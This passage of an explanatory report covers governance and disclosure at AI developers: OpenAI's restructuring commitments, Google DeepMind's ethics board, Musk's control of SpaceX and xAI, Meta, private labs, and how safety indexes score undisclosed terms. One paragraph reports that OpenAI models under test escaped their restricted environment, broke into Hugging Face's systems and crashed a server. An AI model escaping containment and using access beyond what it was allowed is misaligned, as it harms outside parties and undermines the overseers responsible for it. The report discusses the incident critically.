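For most of that year OpenAI seemed to be moving the other way. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, was joining its board and the safety committee. He would be only a non-voting observer at the company.

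Even then, an outsider could easily have mistaken which board Christiano was joining. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both organisations. The Foundation's announcement is better evidence because the Foundation made the appointment. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) also refers to joining the "nonprofit board".

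Whether the appointment met the commitment depends slightly on whose wording one uses.

| Source | Wording of the commitment | Does Christiano's appointment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's announcement | At least two directors, including the committee's chair, off the company's board | Yes |
| California's agreement | At least one "current" nonprofit director, besides the chair, serving only on the nonprofit's board | Arguable, because Christiano was new |
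| OpenAI's website | A second Foundation director will "transition" to serving only there | Not literally, because Christiano moved from neither board |

If "current" means a director who was serving when California signed the agreement, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means someone serving when the deadline arrives, Christiano qualifies. The more generous reading fits the apparent purpose of having a second person whose only duty was to the nonprofit. A new safety specialist may also serve that purpose better than an existing director who had spent a year on both boards. But appointing Christiano left nine of the eleven Foundation directors on both boards, while taking an existing director off the company's board would have left eight.

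Outsiders know this because the Foundation chose to announce the appointment in detail. They could eventually compare the Foundation's tax return with the company's annual report to Delaware, but neither would have shown before the October deadline whether OpenAI would meet it.

### Not For Private Gain's two assessments

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission. It named five signs that would show whether OpenAI took the new structure seriously: directors managing their dual loyalties, an independent director with relevant expertise on the nonprofit's board, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, proper resources for the safety committee, and more openness from OpenAI.

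In its second assessment, in early September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed each of the 20 commitments. It marked five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", meaning it had seen no sign of a breach but often could not check. It marked three as potentially noncompliant and one as partially compliant. The remaining three were uncertain or not yet due. Christiano's appointment a few days later partly met both the director commitment and the campaign's request for someone with relevant expertise.

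One potential breach concerned the independence of the company's directors. OpenAI had promised that most of them would be independent, and Altman was the only one who worked for the company. But the campaign identified six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor's company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Nubank and BNY are customers. A customer relationship may not bias a director much. The company's own board decides whether such ties compromise a director's judgement, and it hasn't explained how it decides.

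The campaign also suspected a breach of the mission-only rule, citing a serious security failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

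Managers may have misjudged the danger, and OpenAI's directors may not have known about it, so the failure doesn't prove that the directors put profit ahead of the mission. The case is useful because it shows the limits of what OpenAI disclosed. The company published a detailed technical report on how the agents behaved and said the safety committee would oversee the investigation. But the public still didn't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings or had approved the tests.

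OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out when a model is safe to release, but it left out the committee's express power to halt a release. OpenAI hadn't updated it since April 2025, so it described the company as it was before the restructuring. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with California's law and the European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework doesn't repeat the older one's assignment of key safety judgements to an internal advisory group. A company can face penalties in California for breaking its published framework, so leaving out a governance promise reduces its legal exposure, whether or not that was OpenAI's reason. In August OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework.

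The campaign wanted OpenAI to fill many of these gaps in its first annual report on the mission, which was due around the end of October 2026. It asked for the contract's definition of safety and security, the occasions when the committee had delayed a model, and how many staff supported the committee. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a report since. The restructuring agreements require a report that demonstrates progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without providing any of those details.

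The Foundation has nevertheless accepted part of the argument for outside scrutiny. When it appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" and credited the attorneys general with strengthening the framework. Christiano went further and wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

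### What a stock-market filing could add

OpenAI has started the IPO process, which is how Anthropic's Trust Agreement became public. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), published on June 8. OpenAI announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Outsiders can't learn anything about OpenAI's boards from the draft until the company publishes it.

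In a public filing, the company would have to include its bylaws and identify the directors it considers independent. The Support and Services Agreement and the contract on the safety committee's approval right could also appear as exhibits, perhaps with redactions, because the company is a party to both. The written consent of September 2024 is less likely to appear because it is an internal decision of the nonprofit.

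The restructuring agreements should also limit OpenAI's freedom if it becomes a listed company. Because the Foundation appoints all its directors, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, like Anthropic. But it has promised the attorneys general a majority-independent board and a fully independent nominating committee, so it couldn't put an executive on that committee as Anthropic has. It would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N rights for a listing, and California would have to be told of any material reduction at least 21 days before the Foundation agreed to it.

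## What is known about who governs Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and other developers?

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratories all belong to listed companies in which one or two founders hold most of the votes. Anyone can look up who holds those votes, but it's much harder to find out who inside each company reviews a dangerous model, or what the directors hear about it. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, most developers have never claimed that a special body will hold them to a mission, so outsiders have fewer promises to check. But Google did agree to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, though the public never saw how the board worked. Elon Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation, and the company later gave up that status without announcing it.

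### Google DeepMind

#### The ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind, then an independent London company, in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. Neither company announced this, and the public found out through a leak to The Information. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed, according to The Guardian, but the company wouldn't name its members, describe its discussions or confirm that it had ever officially met. The newspaper asked several times over the following years and received one on-the-record reply.

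The fullest account comes from *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation in the magazine 1843 that drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. It reported that before the sale, the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would give the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind created. On paper, this gives the board more power than Anthropic's trustees, who can act only through the directors they elect. But neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders don't know who could appoint or remove the board's members, who would decide that DeepMind had built AGI, or whether Google could change the terms.

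DeepMind's founders reportedly also made Google promise that the military wouldn't use their technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for a very wide range of purposes. Without seeing the terms of the sale, nobody can tell whether Google broke the promise, renegotiated it, or never made it in a binding form.

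In March 2019 Google also announced a public board, an outside council of eight people who would meet four times that year to discuss its AI work. Several members proved controversial, and Google cancelled the council after little more than a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). DeepMind's ethics board avoided a similar dispute only because outsiders didn't know who its members were.

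#### The failed talks on independence

DeepMind's managers also wanted more legal independence from Google and proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This account comes from *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

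If the talks had made DeepMind a separate British company with its own governing board, its public articles might have shown what Google could overrule. DeepMind's British subsidiary also has to file articles, but they reveal much less, because a parent company can usually replace a wholly owned subsidiary's directors at any time.

#### Who reviews the models now

Google DeepMind has named two internal safety councils: the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Its Frontier Safety Framework, which explains how it handles severe risks, lists both among the bodies that may review its plans when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. This is more than the public ever learned about the ethics board. But the councils are part of the company they review, and Google doesn't appear to have published rules on whether either could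 stop a release that senior managers wanted.

A reorganisation in August 2026 made the structure harder to understand. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up daily management and became "Chair of GDM" and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) noted that DeepMind hasn't historically had a chair separate from its executives.

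A chair normally leads a board of directors, but the two memos Pichai and Hassabis published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* to announce the change don't mention a board. They describe his job as advising Kavukcuoglu and other managers and working with Pichai on strategy. The title of chair is therefore no evidence that Hassabis can overrule the people now running the laboratory.

Several engineers said in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) that they feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The arrangement has no published terms, so it's hard to say what would count as a breach.

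#### Alphabet's board and stockholders

Control of the parent company, Alphabet, is much clearer. Its Class B stock carries ten votes a share, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold enough of it to have just over half of all votes, so together they can elect every director. Alphabet's proxy statements describe AI oversight in general terms, as a job for the full board and the audit and compliance committee. They don't show whether the directors discussed a particular model before its release, or what would happen if one of DeepMind's councils objected to it.

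Some stockholders have asked Alphabet to disclose more. In June 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that the company report on the risks of misinformation created with its AI, and on how well it was managing them. The proposal won about 18% of the votes. If Page and Brin voted against it, it won more than a third of the votes they didn't control. A separate proposal that year to add AI to the audit committee's formal duties also failed. Such proposals are usually only advisory, so the votes are mainly useful for showing directors how many outside investors are unhappy.

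### xAI and SpaceX

#### The benefit status that xAI dropped

Musk's AI company, xAI, first became publicly known through a state register. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, months before Musk introduced the company. Its benefit status became widely known through Peterson's press exclusive, *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*.

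xAI's status as a Nevada public benefit corporation came with disclosure duties. The company had committed itself to "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required an outside assessment every year and a public report, according to The Decoder. Delaware requires neither an outside assessment nor a public report from its public benefit corporations.

xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024. It made no announcement, but it had to file the change with Nevada's secretary of state, where anyone could find it. Apparently hardly anyone looked. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported the change that August, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* repeated its findings.

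The report that xAI quietly dropped its benefit corporation status is accurate, but "secretly" would be too strong, because the correct information was on a public register for more than a year while the press repeated the old description. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission, which made the change embarrassing, but the timing doesn't show why xAI made it.

#### Musk's control of the combined company

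xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026 and sold stock to the public that June. The filing for that sale covers the AI business too.

Musk has enough votes to choose all eight of SpaceX's directors. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to five, and the two classes together elect the other three. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the total vote after the offering at about 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which SpaceX (2026) later confirmed they had done.

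The same document also gives a figure of 84.4%, which includes shares Musk could get by exercising options. Before the offering, the figure was 85.1%, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

Musk can also vote some shares he hasn't yet earned. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion Class B shares that he will own outright only if the company reaches a series of market-value targets and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. A second grant of about 302 million shares depends partly on building very large data centres in space. Together the two grants give him about 13 billion votes now, roughly a quarter of his total.

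Only holders of a majority of Class B stock can remove Musk from the board or his leadership posts, and he holds that majority. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of investment fund overseers pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself. Anthropic's founders have no such power over the directors whom the Trust elects.

#### What the board does about AI

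SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names every director and shows which class will elect each one. One of the five Class B directors is Donald Harrison, who runs partnerships and corporate development at Google, a direct competitor in AI. The board counts Harrison as independent after considering SpaceX's business with Google. Stock-exchange independence tests mainly concern a director's ties to the company and its managers, so a director who works for a rival can still pass them.

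The filing reveals much less about oversight of AI. SpaceX warns investors about the California and New York laws on frontier models, but it describes the board's role in overseeing risk in a single general paragraph that doesn't mention AI. The board planned an audit committee and a committee for pay and nominations, and could add others later. SpaceX used its exemption as a controlled company to put a director who isn't independent on the pay and nominations committee.

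Outside stockholders will find it hard to ask for more. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, they must have held stock worth $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares, for at least six months. They must also solicit support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since all stockholders except Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, nobody can meet that condition without soliciting Musk.

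Suing is even harder, because a stockholder needs 3% of the outstanding shares, worth more than $25 billion at the offering price of $135, to sue on SpaceX's behalf. At a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, a stockholder with $2 million of stock can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. SpaceX's bylaws send disputes to a Texas business court, or to arbitration if no court will transfer them there, and rule out juries. In a court case about an arbitration award, the parties must file their papers under seal as far as the law allows.

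These terms may spare SpaceX weak, expensive lawsuits, which is the usual argument for them. But litigation has been one of the few ways to learn what happens inside an AI company's board. Testimony in a case Musk brought revealed how often OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays. A similar dispute among SpaceX's stockholders might give outsiders much less evidence.

SpaceX's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, is also fighting a disclosure law in court. It argues that a California requirement to publish summaries of training data violates its right to free speech. The law doesn't cover boards, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeal ruling could threaten other transparency laws. Those could include laws that require developers to publish their safety frameworks.

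### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls the company. He holds stock with ten votes a share, which has given him about 60% of the votes with roughly an eighth of the company's shares. He can elect or remove any director and defeat a proposal even if every other stockholder supports it. Meta has published these facts every year since it went public in 2012.

The published figures show less about how directors deal with Zuckerberg. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, announced a new class of stock that would let him give away most of his shares and keep his votes. The plan would also have let him keep control while taking a government job for two years. A committee of directors was supposed to negotiate the plan on behalf of the other stockholders, but one of its members, the investor Marc Andreessen, was privately texting Zuckerberg about it. Fortune (2016)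 described the messages after a court unsealed them in a stockholder lawsuit. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial.

Everything about the proposed stock had been public, so an investor could have worked out exactly how many votes Zuckerberg would keep. But the investor would not have known that a director on the other side of the negotiation was in private contact with Zuckerberg.

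In 2026 Zuckerberg told Meta's directors that he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions, and Meta responded with a new class of stock, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Sen's article *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

The same gap exists for AI. Meta's yearly proxy statement covers the board's oversight of risk mainly by explaining which committee is responsible for what. Its framework for severe AI risks, published in 2025, leaves decisions about releasing models to senior managers. Neither document would tell an outsider whether directors see the results of safety tests, or how often they have questioned a release. (Meta's Oversight Board, which a trust funds, reviews decisions about posts on its social networks and doesn't oversee the company's directors.)

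Better information about board meetings would help only up to a point, because Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors. If the directors studied the test results for a new model and a majority wanted to delay it, their advice might persuade him, and several resignations would embarrass the company, but any real check on him would depend on influence, not votes. Meta fully discloses its voting structure, but outsiders mostly learn from it that they need to know what Zuckerberg thinks.

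### Private developers

Companies that haven't sold stock to the public vary more, partly because their home countries have different registers.

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, makes the strongest promise of the group. Its founders wrote at launch that its business model would leave safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It has since raised billions of dollars from investors, who commonly ask for board seats, vetoes or both. It hasn't published the terms that would keep them from applying pressure. Its public filings could partly establish facts 1 to 3 and 8, but they wouldn't reveal vetoes in investors' contracts.

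Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is a public benefit corporation. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. If so, she would win even if they all disagreed with her, and a list of directors would be almost useless for predicting a contested decision. An outsider could check her voting power in the charter.

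Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a research company with Sanjay Ghemawat. Pichai described it as an independent public benefit corporation with Google as a founding investor. The announcement included nothing about who would elect the company's directors or what rights Google would get for its investment.

Mistral, the French developer, does not claim to have a special body protecting its mission, but outsiders can read more of its rules for free. It is a flexible type of French company whose articles must set out how it is run, and France publishes companies' articles online. Readers can find facts 1 to 3 and the president's name there, but not private agreements among shareholders. When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025, it announced it would also get a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. The public learned about that seat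 because ASML is a listed company and chose to describe the deal.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek makes no such promises either. China's company register lists shareholders and senior officers, and in early 2025 it showed that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled more than 80% of the company through other firms. These records largely show who elects the directors and who sits on the board. They can't show how much influence Chinese officials have, because officials can make demands of a company without owning shares.

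### Who is asking for trust?

A missing document matters most at companies that have asked outsiders to rely on the arrangement the document describes.

| Developer | Special safeguard | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Ethics board agreed in 2014; internal safety councils now | The board's powers and fate; whether the councils can stop a release |
| xAI | Benefit status until May 2024 | What it did to meet its duties while it had the status |
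| Safe Superintelligence | A business model that protects safety from commercial pressure | What rights investors have |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public benefit status | How the board balances profit and public benefit |
| Meta, SpaceX, Mistral, DeepSeek | No separate guardian with power over the board | How managers and directors weigh AI risks |

Meta's investors and users can see that Zuckerberg controls the company, and Meta has never told them that a trust or foundation would restrain him. They may dislike the arrangement, but Meta hasn't misled them about who controls it. DeepMind's ethics board, by contrast, gave people a reason to feel better about Google's purchase of a leading AI laboratory, but they had to trust the board without knowing any member's name.

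Companies that promise nothing can do as much harm as those that make promises. Frankness about an owner's full control doesn't make a model from SpaceX or DeepSeek any safer, and regulators also need to know how those companies handle dangerous capabilities. If outsiders criticised only broken or unverifiable promises, a developer could most easily avoid criticism by withdrawing its promise, as xAI did.

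## How do outside assessors judge governance they cannot see?

Outside assessors grade AI companies mainly on what the companies write about themselves. They have no agreed way to score what a company leaves out, so two careful assessors can rank the same companies differently. The latest ratings of Anthropic predate the release of its Trust Agreement.

### Grades from expert reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the ratings. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year and hopes to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts used that evidence to grade the companies from A+ to F in six areas. A company's overall grade is the average of the six.

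Only one of the index's 37 indicators covers boards, trusts or ownership. It is about whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. The other three indicators in the same area, Governance & Accountability, are about whistleblowing. The institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. If a reviewer counted the four equally, company structure would make up a quarter of the governance grade and about 4% of the overall grade.

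Anthropic got a B for governance, the highest grade in that area. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai failed. Most of the indicators behind Anthropic's B don't concern its Trust, and the institute publishes only the average of the reviewers' grades, so outsiders can't tell how much the Trust contributed.

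#### What the reviewers knew about the Trust

The reviewers had one paragraph of evidence on Anthropic's structure, which the Future of Life Institute had marked as unchanged since the summer of 2025. The paragraph's only sources are two Anthropic announcements, from 2023 and 2025, and it mentions the stockholders' "failsafe" but not the size of the supermajority the failsafe requires.

Some of the paragraph was out of date. It describes a Trust of five members, but only three trustees were in office on June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. It also states that the Trust would gain a board majority within four years, although the Trust was already entitled to one. And it leaves out the charter's supermajority percentages, which Stein-Perlman had published two years earlier. The missing Trust Agreement therefore explains only part of the problem, because the institute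 could have given its reviewers better evidence from public sources.

The reviewers had even less on most other companies. The evidence on the structure of Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai consists of the words "For-profit company", and the entry for Google DeepMind adds only that it is part of Google. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta isn't mentioned, although it is public. The OpenAI entry is much longer and covers the Foundation's control and its safety committee, but not who can remove directors or the unpublished contract that defines the committee's power over the company.

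When companies disclose so little detail, assessors may give a legal label a lot of weight. In the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic had "demonstrated governance commitment" through its status as a public benefit corporation, though that status alone doesn't make directors accountable to the public.

The reviewers found some gaps without seeing any private documents. The Future of Life Institute told Google DeepMind that it was unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". It also advised Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish their governance structures.

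### Scores for written commitments

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked only at developers' published safety frameworks. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for a subject the framework never mentions to 100% for one it covers in an exemplary way. They weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, and risk governance makes up a quarter of the total. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

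The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. The table compares the five companies that appear in both assessments.

| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, governance | Framework study, overall | Framework study, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | 15% |
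| xAI | F | F | 16% | 16% |

Anthropic comes first in both the index and the framework study, but the assessors disagree about xAI. It failed on governance in the index but scored slightly higher than Meta and Google DeepMind in the framework study. Stelling and colleagues credited xAI for written promises, such as protection for whistleblowers, while the index's reviewers noted that it had no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body. Both judgements can be right, because a company can promise to protect whistleblowers without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

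Assessors also give companies credit for promises before anyone knows whether the companies will keep them. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing safety test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

#### Credit for boards and trusts

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an oversight body outside its board. They based the score on Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company consults the Trust on policy changes and sends it reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. The score doesn't reflect whether the trustees can remove a director or who can take away the trustees' powers.

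OpenAI scored zero on the same criterion, even though a nonprofit controls the company. It scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, because its framework describes the Safety and Security Committee and says the board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic scored 25% for that because it had no such committee at the time, though it has since created one. The scores depended on what each company had written in its safety framework, so a company can score zero even if a foundation appoints all its directors, when the framework doesn't mention the foundation.

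Another criterion rewards companies for describing their governance structure to outsiders. Microsoft scored 90%, and OpenAI, Amazon, South Korea's Naver and the UAE's G42 scored 75%. Anthropic scored 50%, and Google DeepMind and xAI were among four companies that scored 10%. This is a useful measure of openness, but a company could score well by accurately describing a committee that has no power. The researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could, for example, promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence.

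Scoring a single kind of document makes changes easy to see. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that could review its response to a dangerous capability. In version 3.0 it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered one of its scores. The councils may have carried on as before, but outsiders could no longer ask a named body what it had decided.

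#### How independent the ratings are

SaferAI also ranks companies' frameworks on its website. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own section on safety frameworks, although its reviewers chose the grades. Anthropic's framework came first in both assessments, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews were fully separate. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. G42 came second on governance with 38%.

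Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids some of these problems by measuring only openness. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, on subjects such as training data, computing power and rules for users. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while the average was about 40. But none of the original indicators covers who elects a company's directors, so a company could score very well and still keep its voting agreements private.

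### How to score a missing answer

Suppose assessors score two invented companies, Larch and Maple, from 0 to 10 on five questions about the trusts that help govern them. Larch has published all five answers, but Maple has kept two private.

| Question | Larch | Maple | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Who can remove them? | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Who chooses the trustees? | 6 | 7 | 4 |
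| Who can override the trust? | 6 | Undisclosed | 3 |
| What must the company tell the trustees? | 6 | Undisclosed | 4 |

Larch's score is 6.0 however the assessors treat missing answers, but Maple's changes a great deal.

| Treatment of an undisclosed answer | Larch | Maple | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 6.0 | 4.8 | Larch |
| Use the industry average | 6.0 | 6.2 | Maple, narrowly |
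| Leave it out | 6.0 | 8.0 | Maple, easily |

If the assessors give undisclosed terms a zero, they may punish Maple for terms that are excellent but private. Readers would then take the score to mean that the trust is weak, when the assessors know only that its terms are secret. Zero makes sense in an index of transparency, where an undisclosed answer is a failure. It also gives companies a reason to publish.

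An industry average may be too generous a guess for Maple's undisclosed terms, since the company may be hiding them because they are unusually bad. If the average comes only from companies that chose to disclose, it also probably overstates how good typical terms are, because companies with weak terms have more reason to stay silent. How far outsiders should assume the worst depends on why companies keep terms private.

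If assessors leave undisclosed answers out of a company's score, the company can choose which questions count. Larch scored 5 for its rules on removing directors, so it could raise its overall score from 6.0 to 6.25 by no longer publishing them. Its governance would be no better, and outsiders would know less about it.

The assessors could instead publish a range. Maple's score would be 4.8 if both hidden answers deserved zero and 8.8 if both deserved 10. Larch's 6.0 falls inside that range, so readers can't tell from the public evidence which company has the better arrangement. A range makes companies harder to rank, but it shows how much a score depends on the missing documents.

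#### How real assessors treat silence

For one part of the Future of Life Institute's index, staff scored the quality of whistleblowing policies on 29 points and gave a zero wherever they had no information. Mistral says it has a formal policy but hasn't published it, and it averaged 0.5 out of 10. Google DeepMind has no public policy either, but Google described its rules in the institute's survey and averaged 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. The gap between Mistral and Google may therefore reflect who answered the survey more than how well each company treats whistleblowers.

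The reviewers didn't all treat a lack of information the same way when grading. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The lack of reports is weak evidence of good conduct, because employees who feel unsafe may not report anything.

Local practice can also explain some gaps in disclosure. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and warned them that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government has different expectations. If reviewers gave zero for every missing policy, their scores would partly reflect differences between countries.

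### Silence at the largest companies

The same difficulty affects companies outside the group of leading AI developers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland studied whether the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge the risks of AI. They selected the 100 largest companies by market value and 100 at random from the next 900. They then searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and human reviewers decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

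Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. None of the top 100 acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, the listed risk most closely related to who governs an AI company.

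Saeri and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell a company that manages its AI risks well but says nothing from one that doesn't manage them at all. Their figures support this. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some action to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported an action without acknowledging any of the 24 risks. Even companies that did both rarely explained which action addressed which risk.

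The study measures only public statements, so the 62% figure doesn't mean that 62% of large companies ignore AI risks. It also provides no direct evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, neither of which was publicly listed when the researchers chose their sample. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample help fund MIT FutureTech. The researchers say that none of these funders influenced the analysis, and they have published their data and code.

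### Is it fair to grade companies on public material?

Companies can object that all these methods may miss good work they haven't published. When the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI released ratings in July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that the reports didn't take all of the company's safety efforts into account.

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong private practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents, but they say they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal liability, but in their view that exposure is part of the accountability a framework should provide. They ignored research papers and model cards partly to be fair to small companies, which publish far fewer of them than large ones do.

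Assessors have also invited companies to fill the gaps. The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a survey of 35 questions and published the replies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 companies and asked them to correct the record, and 16 responded. Some emails may not have reached the right person, so the low response doesn't show that the other companies had nothing to add. But companies that ignored a direct request for evidence have a weaker case for complaining that an assessor missed it.

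Companies have better grounds for complaint about two of the index's 37 indicators. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably oppose such a ban and still be well governed. Both indicators affect the grade for information sharing, not the one for governance, but they also count towards the overall grade that most people will see.

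The Future of Life Institute also concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. This matters less for claims about a model's behaviour, which outsiders could partly check by testing the model themselves. They have no similar way to check a claim that trustees can remove directors, because the answer depends on the wording of contracts.

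### Grades after the Trust Agreement

The summer index leaves out the Trust Agreement because the institute stopped collecting evidence almost five months before Anthropic's filing. Stelling and colleagues based their scores on Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy, not the version that replaced it in February 2026. Neither result therefore reflects what outsiders now understand about the Trust.

A new assessment could raise or lower Anthropic's governance grade. Reviewers might raise it because Amazon and Google have no vote that could weaken the Trust, or lower it because the founders and employees, acting together, can apparently overrule the trustees. They would also need to decide how to compare Anthropic with companies that have disclosed less. If they marked Anthropic down for a weakness in the Trust Agreement but left OpenAI's grade alone because the contract on its safety committee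 was still private, Anthropic would have earned a better grade by publishing nothing.

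## Why do companies leave these arrangements vague?

AI companies rarely explain why they keep governance terms private, so outsiders infer their motives from what they publish and when. The evidence suggests that Anthropic kept its terms private because doing so had few drawbacks until it wanted to sell stock to the public. Fear of lawsuits and the need to satisfy both investors and safety advocates may also have made it reluctant to disclose them. Some critics concluded in 2024 that Anthropic was hiding a weak Trust. The evidence supports that explanation less well, though they may have been right that the terms were weak at the time.

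### The argument from silence

Stein-Perlman argued in May 2024 that Anthropic's secrecy was itself evidence about the Trust. The argument has three premises:

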